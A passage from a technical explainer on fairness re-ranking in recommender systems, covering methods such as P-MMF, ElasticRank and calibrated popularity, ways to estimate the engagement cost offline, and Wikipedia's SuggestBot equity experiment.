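A widely used method of this type is P-MMF, which Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *P-MMF*. Its name refers to max-min fairness, which means raising the exposure of whoever has least. It maximises

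average relevance of the lists + λ × smallest value of (provider's exposure ÷ provider's weight)

where λ sets how much fairness counts. When a visitor arrives, the software subtracts the current prices, removes providers that have used up a maximum allowance, and shows the highest remaining scores. It then updates the allowances and the prices. The paper bounds how far this falls short of the best plan anyone could have made with full knowledge of the visitors, and the shortfall per visitor shrinks as their number grows.

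Max-min fairness has a weakness as a way to preserve engagement. The provider with the least exposure may have so little because few people want its items, and the method will keep promoting them until the loss of relevance outweighs the gain in fairness, a balance set by λ. P-MMF also counts every position in the list equally, as Tu and colleagues note, so a provider could meet its exposure target with items shown only at the bottom.

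*Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, which Xu, Pang and colleagues published in 2025, treats max-min fairness as one end of a scale. Its method, ElasticRank, has a setting *t* that controls how strongly the software favours groups that are behind. A gain for a richer group counts for

(richer group's utility ÷ poorer group's utility)^(−|*t*|)

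as much as the same gain for a poorer one. If one group has three times the utility of another, its gains count for a third as much at *t* = 1 and a ninth as much at *t* = 2. At *t* = 0 they count equally, and as *t* grows only the worst-off group matters. Tu and colleagues' own method, EquityRank, also adds a correction to relevance, but bases it on each provider's unmet needs.

Chinta, Vinh Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, add the model's uncertainty. Their system orders categories of financial content, each with a target share of first places, and corrects the scores by

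α × (target share − share so far) × uncertainty ÷ time remaining

where α sets the overall strength. Corrections are larger for categories whose predictions are less certain, and they grow as the end of the accounting period approaches.

In their simulation, a hard quota cut the deviation from the targets by 70% and lost 9.89% of predicted engagement, while the graduated correction cut the deviation by 90% and lost only 2.64%. This is a useful warning about crude quotas, though the one they tested was especially crude because it sent any category over its quota to the bottom of the list. The graduated correction also used uncertainty, so the comparison cannot show whether that or the gradual adjustment explains the smaller loss. On logs from the video app Kuaishou, the correction lost only 0.19%, but the categories there started much closer to their targets and needed less correction.

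FARE showed every category to every user and changed only the order, so these figures do not cover the harder problem of choosing 30 articles from thousands. When Chinta and colleagues also gave the controller the goal of variety and weighted it heavily, the deviation from the exposure targets rose from 0.024 to 0.632, which was worse than making no correction.

Methods rank differently depending on the dataset and prediction model, so an operator can't simply pick the one with the best published result. The 2026 study by Xu, Mo and colleagues compared existing methods on seven datasets with three prediction models each, tuning them more than 50 times in every setting, and found that their ranking varied widely. Li and colleagues found similar variation among eight methods tuned to keep about 90% of the original accuracy. On data from the games platform Steam, CPFair gave the most even exposure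 with one prediction model and P-MMF did with another. On Amazon's video and games data, P-MMF was best with the first model and ElasticRank with the second.

### Making similar items repel each other

Pinterest needed varied skin tones in its results without losing variety in other respects, such as a user's different interests. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes its use of greedy re-rankers and of determinantal point processes, which score a whole set of items at once. The method builds a table with an entry for each pair of items:

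entry for *i* and *j* = quality of *i* × quality of *j* × similarity of *i* and *j*

The score of a set is the determinant of its part of the table. For two items with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *s*, it is

*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *s*²)

A pair of good items scores highly if the two are different and close to zero if they are nearly identical. Larger sets work the same way, so adding a sixth picture similar to the first five gains very little.

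To apply this to the five biographies, we can use predicted uptake as the quality and suppose that two biographies have similarity *s* if their subjects have the same gender and zero otherwise. The best set contains only men's biographies when *s* is below about 0.23, and includes one woman's biography above that. It includes the second woman's only when *s* exceeds about 0.96, because the first already provides most of the variety and the second would be similar to it. If the women's biographies had predicted uptakes of 0.8% and 0.5%, *s* would have to reach about 0.80 for even one of them to be included.

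A determinantal point process therefore favors variety but doesn't guarantee any group a particular share. It also doesn't account for which group is underrepresented, so if most of the candidates at the top of a pool were women, the same calculation would push men up the list. Its strength is that the similarity measure can combine many attributes, so the software can balance skin tone against subject and style without a quota for every combination. But someone has to decide how similar two pictures are, and the example shows how much the result depends on that decision. Checking every possible set also takes too long with a large pool, so systems usually build the set one item at a time and may miss the best set.

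### Matching a person's taste for popular items

For little-known films or creators, the problem is often popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to over-recommend what is already popular. Calibrated popularity sets a separate target for each person, based on that person's own history. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, used it at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. The software divides the catalogue into very popular, moderately popular and little-known items, and looks for the list that maximises

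(1 − λ) × relevance of the list − λ × *J*(history, list)

Here *J* measures how much the mix of popular and little-known items on the list differs from the mix in the person's history. *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two mixes' Kullback–Leibler divergences from *M*, where *M* is the average of the two mixes. The simpler Kullback–Leibler divergence between history and list can become infinite when one of them has no items of some kind, which is common with short lists. Testing every possible list would be slow, but *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) reports that adding items greedily, one at a time, works well enough.

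Suppose the five men in the example are famous players, the two women are little known, and 40% of the editor's past edits were to articles on little-known subjects. With two categories and logarithms to base 2, *J* is 0.236 for a list with neither woman, 0.035 with one and zero with both. At λ = 0.9, the value TV 2 used, the three lists score 0.687, 0.859 and 0.860, so the list with both women wins by 0.001. At λ = 0.5, only one woman is included. If the software recorded relevance scores as 0.020 instead of 2.0, relevance would count for a hundredth as much, and both women would be included at λ = 0.5 too. A value of λ from another system is therefore meaningful only if both systems' relevance scores are on the same scale.

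Klimashevskaia and colleagues found two further problems before their main test, when they tried the usual settings of re-ranking ten items and counting the top 20% of the catalogue as popular. First, the re-ranking mostly changed the end of the list, because the first items had such high relevance that nothing displaced them. Viewers saw only six to eight films without scrolling, or three to five on a phone, and too few scrolled far enough to see the changes. Second, under such a wide definition of "popular", most viewers counted as fans of popular films, so fewer than 30% of the test group got a different list. The researchers switched to re-ranking five items and counting only the top 5% as popular. With the original settings, an experiment might have found no loss of engagement simply because most people's recommendations hadn't changed.

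The method also treats each person's history as the right target. An editor who had worked only on famous players would get an unchanged list, even if he had never come across less famous ones. Calibrated popularity is therefore a cautious way to correct a recommender that exaggerates people's tastes, but it is poorly suited to broadening them.

### The score gap and the predicted cost

When every place counts equally, the predicted cost of all these methods comes down to one sum:

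predicted loss = Σ (score of displaced article − score of its replacement)

The loss in engagement depends on how many places change and on the score gap between the weakest articles on the original list and the best available ones from the underrepresented group. The gap widens with each further place. In the example, adding the first biography of a woman lowers the total score by 0.1 points, and adding the second lowers it by a further 0.3. If the pool held a third at 1.3%, it would have to replace the man's biography at 1.8%, a loss of another 0.5 points. Going from one biography of a woman to three would raise the total loss from 1.1% to 10%.

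Singh and Joachims show that the same fairness rule reduces relevance more when the relevance gap between groups is larger. In their job-seeker example, the six applicants' relevance falls in steps of 0.01, with the three men ahead of the three women. Ranking by relevance gives the women 45% less exposure than the men (the paper prints 30%, which does not match its own weights). Requiring equal exposure lowers the ranking's position-weighted relevance from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. They then suppose that the women's relevance is only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The fair ranking stays the same, but the loss rises to about 21%.

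An operator therefore can't tell how much engagement a 40% target would lose without looking at the pool. Two sites could adopt the same target and the same algorithm, and one could lose 0.4% while the other loses 21%. Changing the algorithm can reduce unnecessary losses, such as those from sending articles to the bottom of a list when second place would do, but it can't close a gap in the scores.

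Finding better candidates can reduce the loss. If a deeper search of Wikipedia turned up two women's biographies at 1.6% each, the five-place list would total 8.9 instead of 8.6, and the loss would fall from 4.4% to 1.1%. Pinterest changed the retrieval stage as well as the ranking, for instance by fetching more candidates than it needed and re-ranking them. Li and colleagues note that re-ranking methods are limited by the quality, variety and scores of the candidates they receive.

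A large pool of candidates helps only if scores fall slowly down the ranking. Thousands of candidates are no use if every woman's biography among them scores 0.5%, which might happen to the World Cup editor if his pool were almost entirely men's football.

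## Estimating the cost before launch

A score gap shows only what the software predicts. An operator's logs also record how people responded to past recommendations, and researchers use them in three main ways to estimate how much a change would reduce engagement. They test rankings against parts of people's histories withheld from the system, run regressions on past recommendations, or reweight past responses to reflect what the new system would recommend.

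Suppose the World Cup editor gets a list of ten biographies of men and has a 2% chance of editing each one he sees. The operator wants to replace three of them with biographies of women, each of which he has a 1.5% chance of editing. Edits per hundred lists would fall from 20 to 18.5, a loss of 7.5%. The operator doesn't know these chances, so it has to estimate the loss from logs of the old lists.

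### Accuracy on held-out data

In the most common method, researchers hide part of each person's history, such as the last month, and have the recommender build a list from the rest. They then count how many of the hidden items appear on the list. The hit rate, for example, is the share of people whose list contains at least one hidden item. Researchers repeat the test with stronger and stronger re-ranking for fairness, plot accuracy against a measure of fairness, and use the drop in accuracy to estimate the loss in engagement.

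*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation* (2024) gives results for several recommenders before and after re-ranking. The table shows three of them. Jain's index measures how evenly items share exposure, with a maximum of 1.

| Data and recommender | Hit rate | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, ItemKNN | 76.5% → 58.1% | 0.042 → 0.094 |
| Second dataset, NCL | 13.0% → 7.7% | 0.020 → 0.071 |
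| Second dataset, ItemKNN | 4.0% → 4.7% | 0.483 → 0.589 |

Exposure became more even in all three cases, but the hit rate fell by 24% in the first and 41% in the second, and rose by about 18% in the third. The effect on hit rate can therefore differ widely even between recommenders on the same data.

The method is also biased because it counts every item a person didn't use as a failure, including items the person never came across. Suppose the World Cup editor would find 40% of the men's biographies by himself during the hidden month, but only 5% of the women's. The chance that a listed biography is a hit is then 40% × 2% = 0.8% for a man and 5% × 1.5% = 0.075% for a woman. Replacing three men with three women lowers the hits per hundred lists from 8 to 5.8. The test therefore shows a loss of 27%, although the real loss is 7.5%.

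An item also counts as a hit only if the person used it without the new list's help. An article the editor was about to edit anyway is therefore a success, although recommending it changes nothing, while one he would edit only because of the recommendation is a failure. Both problems tend to exaggerate how much engagement is lost by showing people things they rarely find for themselves.

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, show that the model with the best held-out score can be the wrong choice. They simulated clicks using real data on users and videos, and gave each video an extra feature that had no effect on clicks but was correlated with the users' characteristics. An ordinary model had a 72.5% chance of ranking a clicked video above an unclicked one, compared with 72.2% for a model trained to ignore such correlations.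 When they assigned the feature at random, keeping the same users, videos and clicks, the ordinary model fell to 69.1% and the other to 72.1%. A fairness rule can cause a similar shift, because it changes which items are shown to which people.

The researchers also compared two such models on Spotify's personalised playlists. The models performed about equally on held-out data, but in a live test with millions of users, the one trained to ignore misleading correlations increased the number of tracks streamed by 0.75% and reduced skips by 0.61%. Spotify had achieved gains of the same order by rebuilding its ranking system from scratch.

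Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, compared three recommenders for the video service of the German public broadcaster ARD. In a held-out test, a neural model called Mult-dae scored about 5% higher than the others on NDCG, an accuracy measure that gives more credit for hits near the top of a list. But it did not perform best in the two-week experiment that followed, which had 109,318 users and compared all three recommenders with random and editorial recommendations.

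| | Mult-dae | ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (NDCG) | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Live click-through rate | 3.60% | 3.87% |
| Average share of a video played | 44.7% | 49.7% |
| Recommendations from the most popular 2% of videos | 84.2% | 79.4% |

ItemKNN, a much older method that recommends items similar to those a person has already used, did better on both live measures, although the difference in clicks was not statistically significant. It also recommended fewer of the most popular videos. The held-out test showed a trade-off between accuracy and popularity bias that did not appear in the live results.

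Held-out tests that are biased against less popular items would produce this pattern, but ARD's experiment can't confirm that explanation. The models differed in many ways, and the live system also applied rules such as removing videos that a person had already watched. Neither ARD nor Spotify was testing a fairness rule, but their results show that an offline difference of a few per cent is too small to show which system people will use more.

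### Regression on past recommendations

A regression on past recommendations avoids one of these problems, because people had a chance to see every item in the data. Houtti and colleagues used this method before their live experiment on SuggestBot. They collected the program's recommendations from 2021, then removed editors who had made fewer than 100 edits that year. They also removed any recommendation whose recipient made no Wikipedia edits in the following 30 days. This left 82,650 recommendations, in 2,755 lists sent to 375 editors.

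They wanted to know whether an article's group affected its chance of an edit within 30 days, after accounting for other differences. They used a mixed model, which gives each editor a separate starting level so that a few very active people don't distort the comparison:

log odds of an edit = constant + editor's level + control variables + group

The odds are the chance of an edit divided by the chance of no edit. The researchers considered eight control variables, including an article's readership and the editor's total number of edits. They added them one at a time and kept the three that significantly improved the model's fit: the type of work, the age of the editor's account and the article's predicted quality.

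The odds of editing a suggested article were about a quarter as high for editors with the oldest accounts as for those with the newest. The odds of being edited were 1.8 times as high for the highest-quality articles as for the lowest-quality ones, so editors did not simply choose the articles that needed the most help. Suggestions to merge two articles did badly, partly because Wikipedia does not record a merge as an edit.

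Houtti and colleagues then added gender, geography and important topics in three separate models. The odds ratios below come from the models' coefficients, and the approximate 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with the data) come from the coefficients and t-statistics.

| Group | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of women | Biographies of men | 0.39 | 1.48 | 1.17 to 1.86 |
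| Articles that aren't biographies | Biographies of men | −0.19 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Global South | Global North | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.06 |
| Both regions or neither | Global North | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Important topics | Other topics | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.71 to 1.08 |

The odds of an edit were about one and a half times as high for biographies of women as for biographies of men. If a man's biography had a 2% chance of being edited, a similar biography of a woman would have about a 2.9% chance. The differences for the Global South and important topics were not significant, but their intervals include odds more than 25% lower. There were too few biographies of transgender and non-binary people to estimate an effect, so the model's coefficient of −12.48, which would mean almost no chance of an edit, is meaningless.

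The result for biographies of women is evidence against the idea that editors avoid them, but it doesn't show what would happen if SuggestBot recommended more of them. As Houtti and colleagues point out, every article in the data had already passed SuggestBot's relevance filter. A target for biographies of women would add some from further down the candidate pool, which might suit the editor less well.

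In the World Cup editor's case, the three biographies that the rule adds each have only a 1.5% chance of an edit, so edits would fall. An operator who applied the regression result would instead predict a 2.9% chance for each new biography and expect edits per hundred lists to rise from 20 to 22.7, or about 14%. Selection by relevance therefore tends to make this method understate the cost.

The logs also over-represent editors who already liked the subject, because people who had worked on women's biographies probably received more suggestions to edit them. The mixed model adjusts for how often each person edits suggested articles in general, but not for an interest in women's biographies. The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to how people like the World Cup editor, who seldom received these suggestions, would respond. This too would make it understate how much a wider rollout would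 reduce engagement.

Leaving out inactive editors could hide a further cost. If a bad list led someone to stop editing for a month, the researchers' rules would remove that list from the data.

### Reweighting past responses

Counterfactual estimation uses logs from one system to estimate how people would have responded to another. A standard version, inverse-propensity estimation, gives more weight to responses that the new system would produce more often:

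estimated uptake = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ [*r* × (chance under the new system ÷ chance under the old system)]

Here *n* is the number of logged recommendations, and *r* is 1 if the person edited the recommended article and 0 otherwise. The two chances are each system's probability of recommending that article to that person.

Suppose the old system chose a woman's biography 20% of the time, at random, and the new one would do so 40% of the time. Both systems choose in the same way among women's biographies, and in the same way among all other articles.

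| | Women's biographies | Men's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Logged recommendations | 200 | 800 |
| Logged edits | 6 | 16 |
| Weight | 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Reweighted edits | 12 | 12 |

The old system's 1,000 recommendations led to 22 edits, a rate of 2.2%. The reweighted total is 24 edits, so the estimated rate for the new system is 2.4%. This calculation requires the old system to have made random choices with known probabilities, but unlike a regression, it doesn't need a model of why people edit.

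Most recommenders don't randomize what they show. SuggestBot, for example, takes the first article that passes its filters, so the next one has no chance of appearing in that place. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019) describes one solution, which is to include listening sessions where the service shuffled playlists completely at random. Listeners who press shuffle already expect some randomness, so this probably did little to harm their experience.

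Without random choices, the formula can't estimate responses to items that the old system never showed. Suppose the World Cup editor's logs contain no women's biographies. The seven men's biographies that stay on his list contribute 14 edits per hundred lists, and the three women's biographies contribute nothing because the logs hold no responses to reweight, so the estimate is a 30% loss. A common correction divides the result by the average weight, which is 0.7 here. That gives 20 edits and no loss, but this amounts to assuming that he would respond to the women's biographies as he did to the men's.

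The uncorrected formula overstates the loss of engagement because it counts missing responses as failures, while the corrected formula usually understates the loss if the new items are less relevant than the old ones. An operator can detect the problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. A much lower value means the logs don't cover everything the new system would show.

Items that the old system showed very rarely cause a different problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 logged recommendations had been women's biographies, each would need a weight of 40 to represent a system that shows them 40% of the time. A single extra edit would raise estimated uptake by 4 percentage points. A standard measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

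(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

It is 800 in the original example but only about 61 in this one. Large weights make the estimate unstable but don't bias it. Operators often cap them. This steadies the estimate but undercounts engagement with rarely shown items, so the estimate again exaggerates the loss of engagement.

Whole lists are even harder to evaluate, because the old system may never have produced the exact list that the new one would. Estimators for lists therefore need extra assumptions about how one item affects the response to the next. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) compares several estimators' predictions with the results of a live experiment, in which a music service tested four ways of shuffling playlists on about four million users over six weeks. An operator with data from a past experiment could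 run the same check before relying on an estimator to predict the effect of a new fairness rule.

### Spotify's estimates of relevance and satisfaction

In *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues studied fairness to artists on Spotify. They used counterfactual estimation so that they could compare many ways of recommending playlists without running a live test of each. Their data covered about 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field.

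To measure fairness, the researchers sorted artists into ten equal-sized groups by popularity. For each set of tracks, they took the square root of the number of artists from each group and added the results. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* explains that the square root rewards variety, because a second artist from the same group adds less than the first artist from a new one. A set with one artist from each group would score 10, while a set with ten artists from a single group would score about 3.2.

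One of their methods ranked playlists by a weighted average:

β × relevance + (1 − β) × fairness

Another method guaranteed a minimum level of relevance, and a third adjusted the amount of fairness to each listener's apparent taste for varied artists. *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4* (Mehrotra and Carterette, 2020) lists the estimated results, with the fairness measure labeled "diversity" and satisfaction given relative to ranking by relevance alone.

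| Method | Loss of diversity | Loss of relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (β = 1) | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fairness only (β = 0) | 0% | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted average (β = 0.7) | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Minimum relevance of 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Adjusted to each listener | 15% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

Choosing playlists only for fairness reduced satisfaction by 32.2% according to the slides and 35% according to the survey. Few playlists scored highly on both relevance and fairness, so this approach gave up a lot of relevance. The survey also reports that satisfaction fell little when fairness had at most 20% of the weight.

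Surprisingly, relevance and satisfaction did not move together. The method that adjusted to each listener lost more than twice as much relevance as the weighted-average method, yet its estimated satisfaction rose. If these estimates are right, an operator who assumed that lower predicted relevance meant lower satisfaction would have rejected the best method in the table.

But the slides give no confidence intervals, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is noise. The gains of 4.4% and 12.1% are also estimates from logs, without a live test of these methods. The study is stronger evidence that recommendations can be made fairer with little loss of satisfaction than it is for any particular gain.

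### Using predictions to fill the gaps

When logs contain no responses to an item, an operator can use the recommender's predictions instead. The simplest method is to add up the score gaps. Predictions are available for every item, but any errors in them carry over to the estimated loss. If the World Cup editor has a 1.5% chance of editing each woman's biography but the recommender predicts 1%, the estimated loss will be 15% instead of 7.5%. If it predicts 2%, the estimated loss will be zero.

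Predictions based on past edits are probably too low for articles that people rarely find, which would exaggerate the expected loss of engagement. They can also be too high, for instance if the only women's biographies in the training data were unusually good matches for their editors and the model predicts equally good matches for the rest.

The small losses that Chinta and colleagues reported for their graduated correction are estimates of this kind. They calculated each loss from the predicted scores that the system used to order the content. On the Kuaishou data, the click model that produced those scores also simulated the user when they trained two other versions of the system. Adding more simulated users would not have revealed an error in the click model, because they would all have behaved as it predicted.

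### Deciding what to test live

For the World Cup editor, the methods produced estimates ranging from a 30% loss to a 14% gain, when the true loss was 7.5%. Averaging the estimates would not help, because their errors have different causes and needn't cancel out. A wide spread is mainly a sign that the logs contain too little information about the change.

Published research offers few results for correcting such estimates. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for studies that tested ways of reducing bias either in live use or in simulations with repeated retraining. Only 24 of 347 papers qualified. Of those, 54% measured only performance, 17% only fairness and 29% both. The 29% is seven studies, though the figure in the abstract is six. The review also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline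 tests that did not account for how a recommender changes when it retrains on new responses.

Offline analysis of logs and candidate pools can show how many lists a rule would change, whether each pool has enough underrepresented items, and how far down the ranking the software must go to find them. Offline estimates can rule out extreme options, such as Spotify's fairness-only method, when the predicted loss is far larger than any plausible error in the estimate. If the old system made enough random choices among the same items, reweighting its logged data can give a usable estimate of users' immediate response.

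An operator without such logs can start collecting them. SuggestBot could fill one of its 30 places with a random choice from the next few hundred suitable articles and record each article's probability of being chosen. This would put a small part of each list at risk, and the operator could use the responses to estimate how quickly uptake declines lower in the pool.

A live test is necessary when the rule would show people items the old system almost never recommended to them, or when the decision depends on a difference of a few per cent. It is also the only way to find out whether a few unwanted suggestions put people off the whole list, because earlier logs contain no reactions to the new lists.

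## The controlled experiment on Wikipedia's SuggestBot

Between September 7 and December 31, 2022, Houtti and colleagues changed what SuggestBot recommended to 281 Wikipedia editors. In their regression on old recommendations, editors had seemed happy to work on women's biographies, but SuggestBot had picked all of those biographies for their relevance. In the experiment, it had to search further down its candidate sets for underrepresented articles, as an operator with a target for such articles would have to do.

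The data cover 39,990 recommendations in 1,333 lists of 30, and the average editor received fewer than five lists. The researchers left out any recommendation whose recipient made no Wikipedia edits in the following 30 days, as they did in their regression.

### Changing one place at a time

During the experiment, SuggestBot applied one of three extra filters to a random 55% of the places on its lists. The filters looked for biographies of women (or of transgender or non-binary people), articles about the Global South, or articles from 11 WikiProjects on important topics. In half of the filtered places, SuggestBot recommended the article it found (an "equity article"). In the other half, it recommended a reduced-relevance control, a similarly distant article from outside the filter's category. This created two groups for each filter, and each place on a list had a 9.17% chance of being assigned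 to any one of the six groups.

According to the project's log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *SuggestBot Experimentation*, the team first spent several weeks on an algorithm that re-ranked articles using weights, but none of the weights they tried changed the lists much. As at TV 2, testing lists that had barely changed would have revealed little. The filter they used instead was cruder, but it reliably changed what people saw.

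Sometimes the software could not find a suitable article. The team considered filling such a place with a random article that passed the ordinary filters, but chose to fall back on the most relevant one and count it as unchanged. This happened in roughly 1,800 places, judging by the size of the groups:

| Group | Planned share | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 19,805 |
| Gender, equity | 9.17% | 3,781 |
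| Gender, control | 9.17% | 3,533 |
| Global South, equity | 9.17% | 3,284 |
| Global South, control | 9.17% | 3,181 |
| Important topics, equity | 9.17% | 3,361 |
| Important topics, control | 9.17% | 3,045 |

The average list had about 15 unchanged articles, eight equity articles and seven controls.

The fallback protects editors from absurd suggestions. If the World Cup editor's pool had no woman's biography that needed sources, he got an article about another footballer. But the fallback makes the groups slightly less comparable, because editors whose pools held few underrepresented articles contributed more to the unchanged group and less to the equity groups. These editors may also have been the ones who would have liked the equity articles least. A cleaner design would check that a suitable article exists before the random draw, or would analyse each place according to the group it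 was drawn for, whichever article filled it.

Randomising places in the suggestion lists rather than people has a large advantage. Some editors act on many suggestions and others on almost none, so with only 281 editors, an unlucky split could have put most of the active ones in one group. Instead, nearly every editor received articles of every kind, and the researchers could compare responses from the same people. The disadvantage is that no group of editors received wholly unchanged lists, which matters a great deal for the claim about overall engagement.

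### Less relevant, or about a woman?

Unlike the article it replaces, an equity article is about an underrepresented subject, and it also ranks lower in relevance. If editors ignore it, either difference could be the reason, so the experiment includes controls to separate the two effects.

Suppose SuggestBot is filling a place on the World Cup editor's list, and these are the next four articles that pass its ordinary filters:

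| Order | Subject | When the software picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male striker | Unchanged place |
| 2 | Male goalkeeper | – |
| 3 | Female midfielder | Equity place |
| 4 | Male referee | Control place |

For a control, the software finds the woman's biography as it would for an equity place, then skips it and takes the next article that is not about a woman.

Suppose the editor has a 2.0% chance of editing the striker's article and a 1.5% chance of editing the midfielder's. If his chance for the referee is also 1.5%, the loss comes from moving down the list, and he is as willing to write about a woman as about a man equally far down it. If his chance for the referee is 1.9%, moving down the list lowers his chance only slightly, and most of the loss has to do with the midfielder's article itself. An operator could reduce the first kind of loss by finding better candidates, but that wouldn't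 help if the editor dislikes the subject.

The comparison works only if the controls are about as relevant as the equity articles. SuggestBot combines three algorithms with no common scale of relevance, so Houtti and colleagues counted how many candidates the software passed over before it found each article. For unchanged places, it passed over an average of 461 candidates.

| Filter | Equity articles | Controls |
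|---|---|---|
| Gender | 865 | 834 |
| Global South | 697 | 675 |
| Important topics | 789 | 750 |

The match is close. The controls rank higher on average, which is slightly odd because each one ranks below the equity article found in the same search. Perhaps the software ran out of candidates more often when looking for controls, and the average excludes those failed searches, which would have been the longest.

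These counts show that the software searched much further down its ranking for equity articles, so the experiment tested a large drop in rank. They don't show how much less the articles appealed to editors, who might like the 865th candidate nearly as much as the 461st, or far less.

Another weakness of the gender controls is that they exclude women but don't have to be biographies. A control for the World Cup editor could be an article about a stadium or a tournament. In the researchers' earlier regression, articles that weren't biographies had lower odds of an edit than biographies of men, so women's biographies might do better than their controls because editors prefer biographies. To isolate gender, the software would have had to pick the next biography of a man as the control.

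### How editors responded within the lists

Editors acted on 599 of the 39,990 recommendations, or 1.5%. Uptake was also 1.5% for the gender and Global South equity articles, and 1.1% for those on important topics.

Houtti and colleagues then used the same kind of mixed model as before to make six comparisons, each between one group of equity articles and either the unchanged articles or that group's own controls. A negative coefficient means the equity articles had lower odds of an edit, and a *t*-statistic is significant only if it is beyond about ±2.

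| Equity articles | Edited | Against unchanged articles | Against controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57 of 3,781 | −0.12 (*t* = −0.80) | 0.27 (*t* = 1.37) |
| Global South | 50 of 3,284 | −0.12 (*t* = −0.72) | 0.02 (*t* = 0.07) |
| Important topics | 37 of 3,361 | −0.13 (*t* = −1.03) | 0.33 (*t* = 1.37) |

None of the differences is significant. Taken at face value, the coefficients mean that the odds of an edit were 11% to 12% lower for equity articles than for unchanged articles. Compared with the controls, the odds were 31% higher for gender, 2% higher for the Global South and 39% higher for important topics.

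We can put the two columns together to split the effect for gender into its parts:

−0.12 (total) = −0.39 (lower relevance) + 0.27 (subject)

The −0.39 for the controls is the difference between the other two numbers, and the paper does not report it. It would mean that the odds of an edit were about a third lower for controls than for unchanged articles. The same subtraction gives −0.14 for the Global South and −0.46 for important topics. If these estimates are right, editors respond less to less relevant articles, and the appeal of the underrepresented subject partly makes up for this. But each figure combines two noisy estimates, and for gender the second may partly reflect editors' liking for biographies.

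Houtti and colleagues overstate their results in concluding that, with relevance held constant, editors were "slightly *more* likely" to edit underrepresented articles. All three estimates are in that direction, but the one for the Global South is practically zero and the other two could easily be due to chance.

The weak result for the Global South is consistent with what the project's planners thought before the experiment. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recommendation Equity*, a set of working notes from that time, records their view that attempts to steer editors work better for gender than for geography, because people like to write about places they know.

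Outside the three equity groups, editors acted on 455 of 29,564 recommendations, or 1.54%. The raw odds for important topics were about 29% lower, but the model estimates a difference of only 12% from unchanged articles. The model's adjustment for individual editors may explain some of the discrepancy, since the fallback rule gave some editors more important-topic articles than others. Still, an operator who wants to promote important topics should take the raw figure seriously and not plan around a 12% loss.

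Equity articles filled about 26% of places, and by the models' estimates, each was about 12% less likely to lead to an edit than an unchanged article. If editors treated the rest of the list as usual, the predicted loss across the whole list is about 3% of edits (0.26 × 12%). The controls would have reduced edits more, by roughly 7% on the implied figures above, but an operator would not include them in a permanent system.

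### Did the lists as a whole do worse?

That 3% depends on the assumption that the equity articles did not affect uptake of the other articles in the list. Suppose editors would have acted on 2.0% of recommendations from an ordinary list, but the odd mixture made them skim every list so quickly that uptake fell to 1.5% for all kinds of article. Comparisons within lists would show no difference, even though editors had made a quarter fewer edits.

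The opposite error is also possible. An editor with time for one article per list might pick an equity article instead of an unchanged one. Uptake of the unchanged articles would then fall, and the equity articles would look good by comparison, even though total uptake stayed the same.

Houtti and colleagues also compared total uptake with that of two earlier years, because their change could affect every recommendation. Uptake was lower than in both years. To check whether the experiment was responsible, they looked at August, just before it began.

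| Year | August | September to December |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2022 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Uptake was already down in August 2022 and then rose during the experiment. The researchers took this to confirm that the decline came from a general fall in editing on English Wikipedia after the surge from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had faded.

This is good evidence that the experiment did not cause most of the fall, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect. To measure the effect, we need to estimate what uptake would have been that autumn with ordinary lists, and the estimate depends on which earlier year we use. If uptake had risen from August as it did in 2021, it would have gone from 1.2% to 1.2 × 2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.5%, the same as the observed figure, so the experiment had no effect. If it had stayed flat as in 2020, it would have been 1.2%, and the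 experiment *increased* uptake by a quarter. This evidence is too weak to make such an increase believable. But if the normal change between August and autumn can vary by that much from year to year, we could easily miss a 10% loss.

Rounding adds more uncertainty, because an August figure of 1.2% could be anything from 1.15% to 1.25%. That range alone moves the prediction based on 2021 from about 1.4% to 1.6%.

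August 2022 also includes a few experimental lists, because the experiment launched on August 29 for subscribers and on September 7 for people who request single lists, according to the log on Wikimedia Phabricator. Many editors with an ordinary August list also received an experimental one before their 30 days were up, and they may have spent time on the new list that they would otherwise have spent on the old one. The effect is probably small, but it would lower the August figure and make the autumn look better by comparison.

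The researchers again removed inactive editors from the data, so the comparison across years also leaves out anyone who stopped editing because of an unappealing list.

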